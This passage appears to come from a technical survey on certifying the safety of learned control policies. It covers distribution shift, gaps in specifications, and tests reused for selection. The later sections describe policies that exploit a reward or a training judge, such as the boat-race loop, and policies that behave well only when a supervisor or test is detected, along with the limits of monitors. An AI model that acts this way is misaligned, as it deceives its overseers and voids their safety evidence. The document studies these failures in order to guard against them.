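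Simulators only help choose the stake, so a bad simulator widens the interval but never invalidates it. The engineer can also check the result after every trial and stop at any time. In the experiments, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of earlier methods, but only 10% narrower with ten trials or fewer. The method bounds an average, so it can limit only the overall probability of a violation.

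### A different mix of configurations

A bound on the violation risk holds for the distribution that produced the test configurations. If the distribution changes but no configuration becomes more than c times as likely, the risk rises at most c-fold, because it is the total probability of the failing configurations.

For the car that brakes at 60 m, a hard winter could change the mix of roads like this:

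| | Dry | Wet | Ice | Violation risk | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 70% | 25% | 5% | 5% | +25 m |
| Hard winter | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% | +5 m |

Ice becomes six times as likely, and the risk rises by exactly that factor, while the average margin stays positive.

To keep the risk below 5% under any change with c = 6, the engineer has to certify a risk of 0.83% under the original distribution. At 95% confidence, this takes 358 tests without a failure instead of 59. The protection requires few extra tests if c is small and known. It fails if the new distribution includes a configuration that had probability 0 before, such as a road with a = 1, because no finite c covers it.

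*SPoRt* (2025) proves a similar bound for changes in the starting states, the dynamics or the policy itself. The bound multiplies together a separate factor for every time step. If each step can make an outcome 1% more likely, the risk can grow 2.7-fold over 100 steps and almost 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps. For long episodes, the bound is useful only if the change is very small.

An engineer who knows the new distribution can instead reweight the old tests, for example by counting icy roads six times as heavily. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested reweighting on a classifier that answers a request only when it is confident enough. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of the total, the share of correct answers fell to 75%. Exact reweighting restored it to 94%, but the classifier then answered only 46% of requests.

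Reweighting cannot help if the same configurations start to produce different outcomes. Worn tyres, for instance, lengthen the stopping distance on every road even if the weather stays the same. When *Available Guardrails* simulated this kind of change in 10% of cases, recalibrating with fresh data made the classifier stop answering altogether.

The policy's own actions can also change the distribution. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) studies controllers that keep a power grid safe if any one component fails. The controller influences the state of the grid, so past data may not represent the states the controller will encounter. Reweighting that data would require the ratio between old and new probabilities, which is unknown, so the method calibrates on a fresh sample from actual operation. This is the most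 reliable remedy, but the sample is available only once the system is running and becomes outdated when conditions change again. Wan and colleagues describe methods that recalibrate continuously, but the guarantees of these methods hold only in the long run, not after any particular number of cases.

*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) keeps the distribution of its stress tests separate from an agreed distribution of operating conditions. The stress tests show where the policy fails, but the failure rate has to come from the agreed distribution, because a search for failures produces hard cases far more often than they occur in use.

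### What the specification leaves out

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a distinction between robustness problems and specification problems. Each of its small simulated worlds has a reward, which the learner receives, and a hidden performance score, which measures what the designer wants. Any difficulty in a world is a robustness problem if the reward and the score are identical, and a specification problem if they differ.

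In one of the robustness problems, the path past a lake of lava shifts by one cell between training and testing. The reward correctly penalises falling in, and a policy fails only because it has learned the old position. In a boat race, by contrast, the learner earns 3 points whenever it enters a marked tile clockwise, so it can earn as much by moving back and forth over one tile as by completing laps. If an engineer varied the wind and the boat's speed without blocking this trick, the policy could have high worst-case, average and tail values and still never complete a lap.

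The same can happen with a safety specification. The car that brakes at 110 m meets □(gap > 0) on every road with a between 2 and 8, as does a car that never sets off. Suppose another car follows 15 m behind the braking car at the same speed, and its driver brakes equally hard but one second later. The second car would travel 20 m further before stopping, so it hits the first one on every road. More tests on different roads would only confirm that the certified policy meets the specification.

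In *RL-STPA*, all 20 baseline flights counted as successes even though the drone flew closer to obstacles than its 0.25 m minimum. More generally, Wan and colleagues found that across the benchmarks that check safety separately from task completion, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

Engineers can add the missing requirements only if they think of them. Some recent systems ask a language model to write the checks. Wan and colleagues point out that one such system, Code-as-Monitor, confirms that the generated code runs but not that it captures what the task requires. Human judgement is closer to what people want, but it is expensive, and studies rarely report how often the human judges are wrong. Even a correct specification needs correct inputs. A simulator provides the exact position of every object, while a real robot has to estimate it from its sensors.

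### Tests that helped to choose the policy

Suppose an engineer tests 20 policies on the same 59 roads, and each has a violation risk just above 5%. Each policy passes all 59 tests with probability 4.8%. If the policies fail on unrelated sets of roads, the probability that at least one passes is 63%. If the engineer picks a policy that passed and reports 95% confidence that its risk is at most 5%, the claim would be false.

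The Bonferroni correction for 20 policies raises the number of clean tests from 59 to 117 for each policy, or 2,340 episodes in total. Running 59 tests on each policy to choose one, then 59 fresh tests on the chosen policy, takes only 1,239 episodes. Fresh tests also work when training involves comparing too many policies to count. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) certifies the final policy this way, on independent trajectories that start from states in the deployment distribution.

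Fresh tests restore the stated confidence only if the engineer accepts the result instead of changing the policy and testing again. Curcio and colleagues restart their verification after each change to the policy, but if ten successive policies all have a risk just above 1%, the chance that at least one passes a test of the 1% bound at 99% confidence is almost 10%. One solution is to give attempt number t a share 1/(t(t + 1)) of the permitted error probability, a rule that Chen and Weng use for repeated looks at the same data. The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 1. For a risk bound of 1% with 99% confidence overall, the first attempt then needs 528 tests without a failure and the tenth needs 926, compared with 459 for a single attempt.

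A small change to a certified policy does not always require new tests. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) carries a guarantee over to an updated policy by subtracting the largest effect the update could have. If the car brakes at 58 m instead of 60 m, its margin falls by 2 m on every road, so a guaranteed margin of +10 m becomes +8 m. For a neural network, the effect of an update is much harder to bound.

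Reuse causes a different problem when a policy trains against an automatic judge. Training pushes the policy towards behaviour that the judge overrates, so the judge's measured error rate no longer applies. Wan and colleagues propose scoring the policy before and after training with a panel of other judges not used in training. If the policy's score rises by 20 points under the training judge but only 5 under the panel, the panel's scores support only a quarter of the improvement. This check can still miss errors that all the judges share, and Wan and colleagues note that robotics researchers have yet to measure how far a policy can exploit a learned judge.

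### Policies that behave differently in tests

Tests are evidence about deployment only if the policy behaves the same way in both. Leike and colleagues illustrate the problem with a world in which a supervisor is present in half of all episodes and the learner can see whether it is there. The learner loses 30 points for taking a shortcut when the supervisor is present, and nothing otherwise. The policy with the highest reward therefore takes the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent. If every test takes place under supervision, this policy passes them all. Leike and colleagues compare it to the diesel cars that changed their behaviour when they detected an emissions test.

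Some advanced models can recognise tests, so whether a model is being tested is a parameter that tests cannot vary. In the terms used for changes of distribution, unsupervised episodes have probability 0 in the tests and a high probability in use, so no finite c limits the increase in risk.

Leike and colleagues suggest inspecting the policy at random times during operation, so that it always has an incentive to behave as if it were being watched. This works only if the policy cannot detect when it is being inspected. Another remedy is to penalise the policy for acting differently when the supervisor is present, but the designer then needs to know which signals reveal the supervisor's presence. Monitors that read the policy's internal signals can raise an alarm during operation, but Wan and colleagues warn that these signals measure how familiar a situation looks to the policy, so the monitors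 may miss a failure that looks familiar.

An engineer can prevent a simple policy from distinguishing a test from real use by restricting its inputs. For example, a braking rule that receives only the gap and the speed cannot distinguish a test track from a street. A policy that needs camera images to drive may be able to distinguish them, and removing the images would leave it unable to drive.
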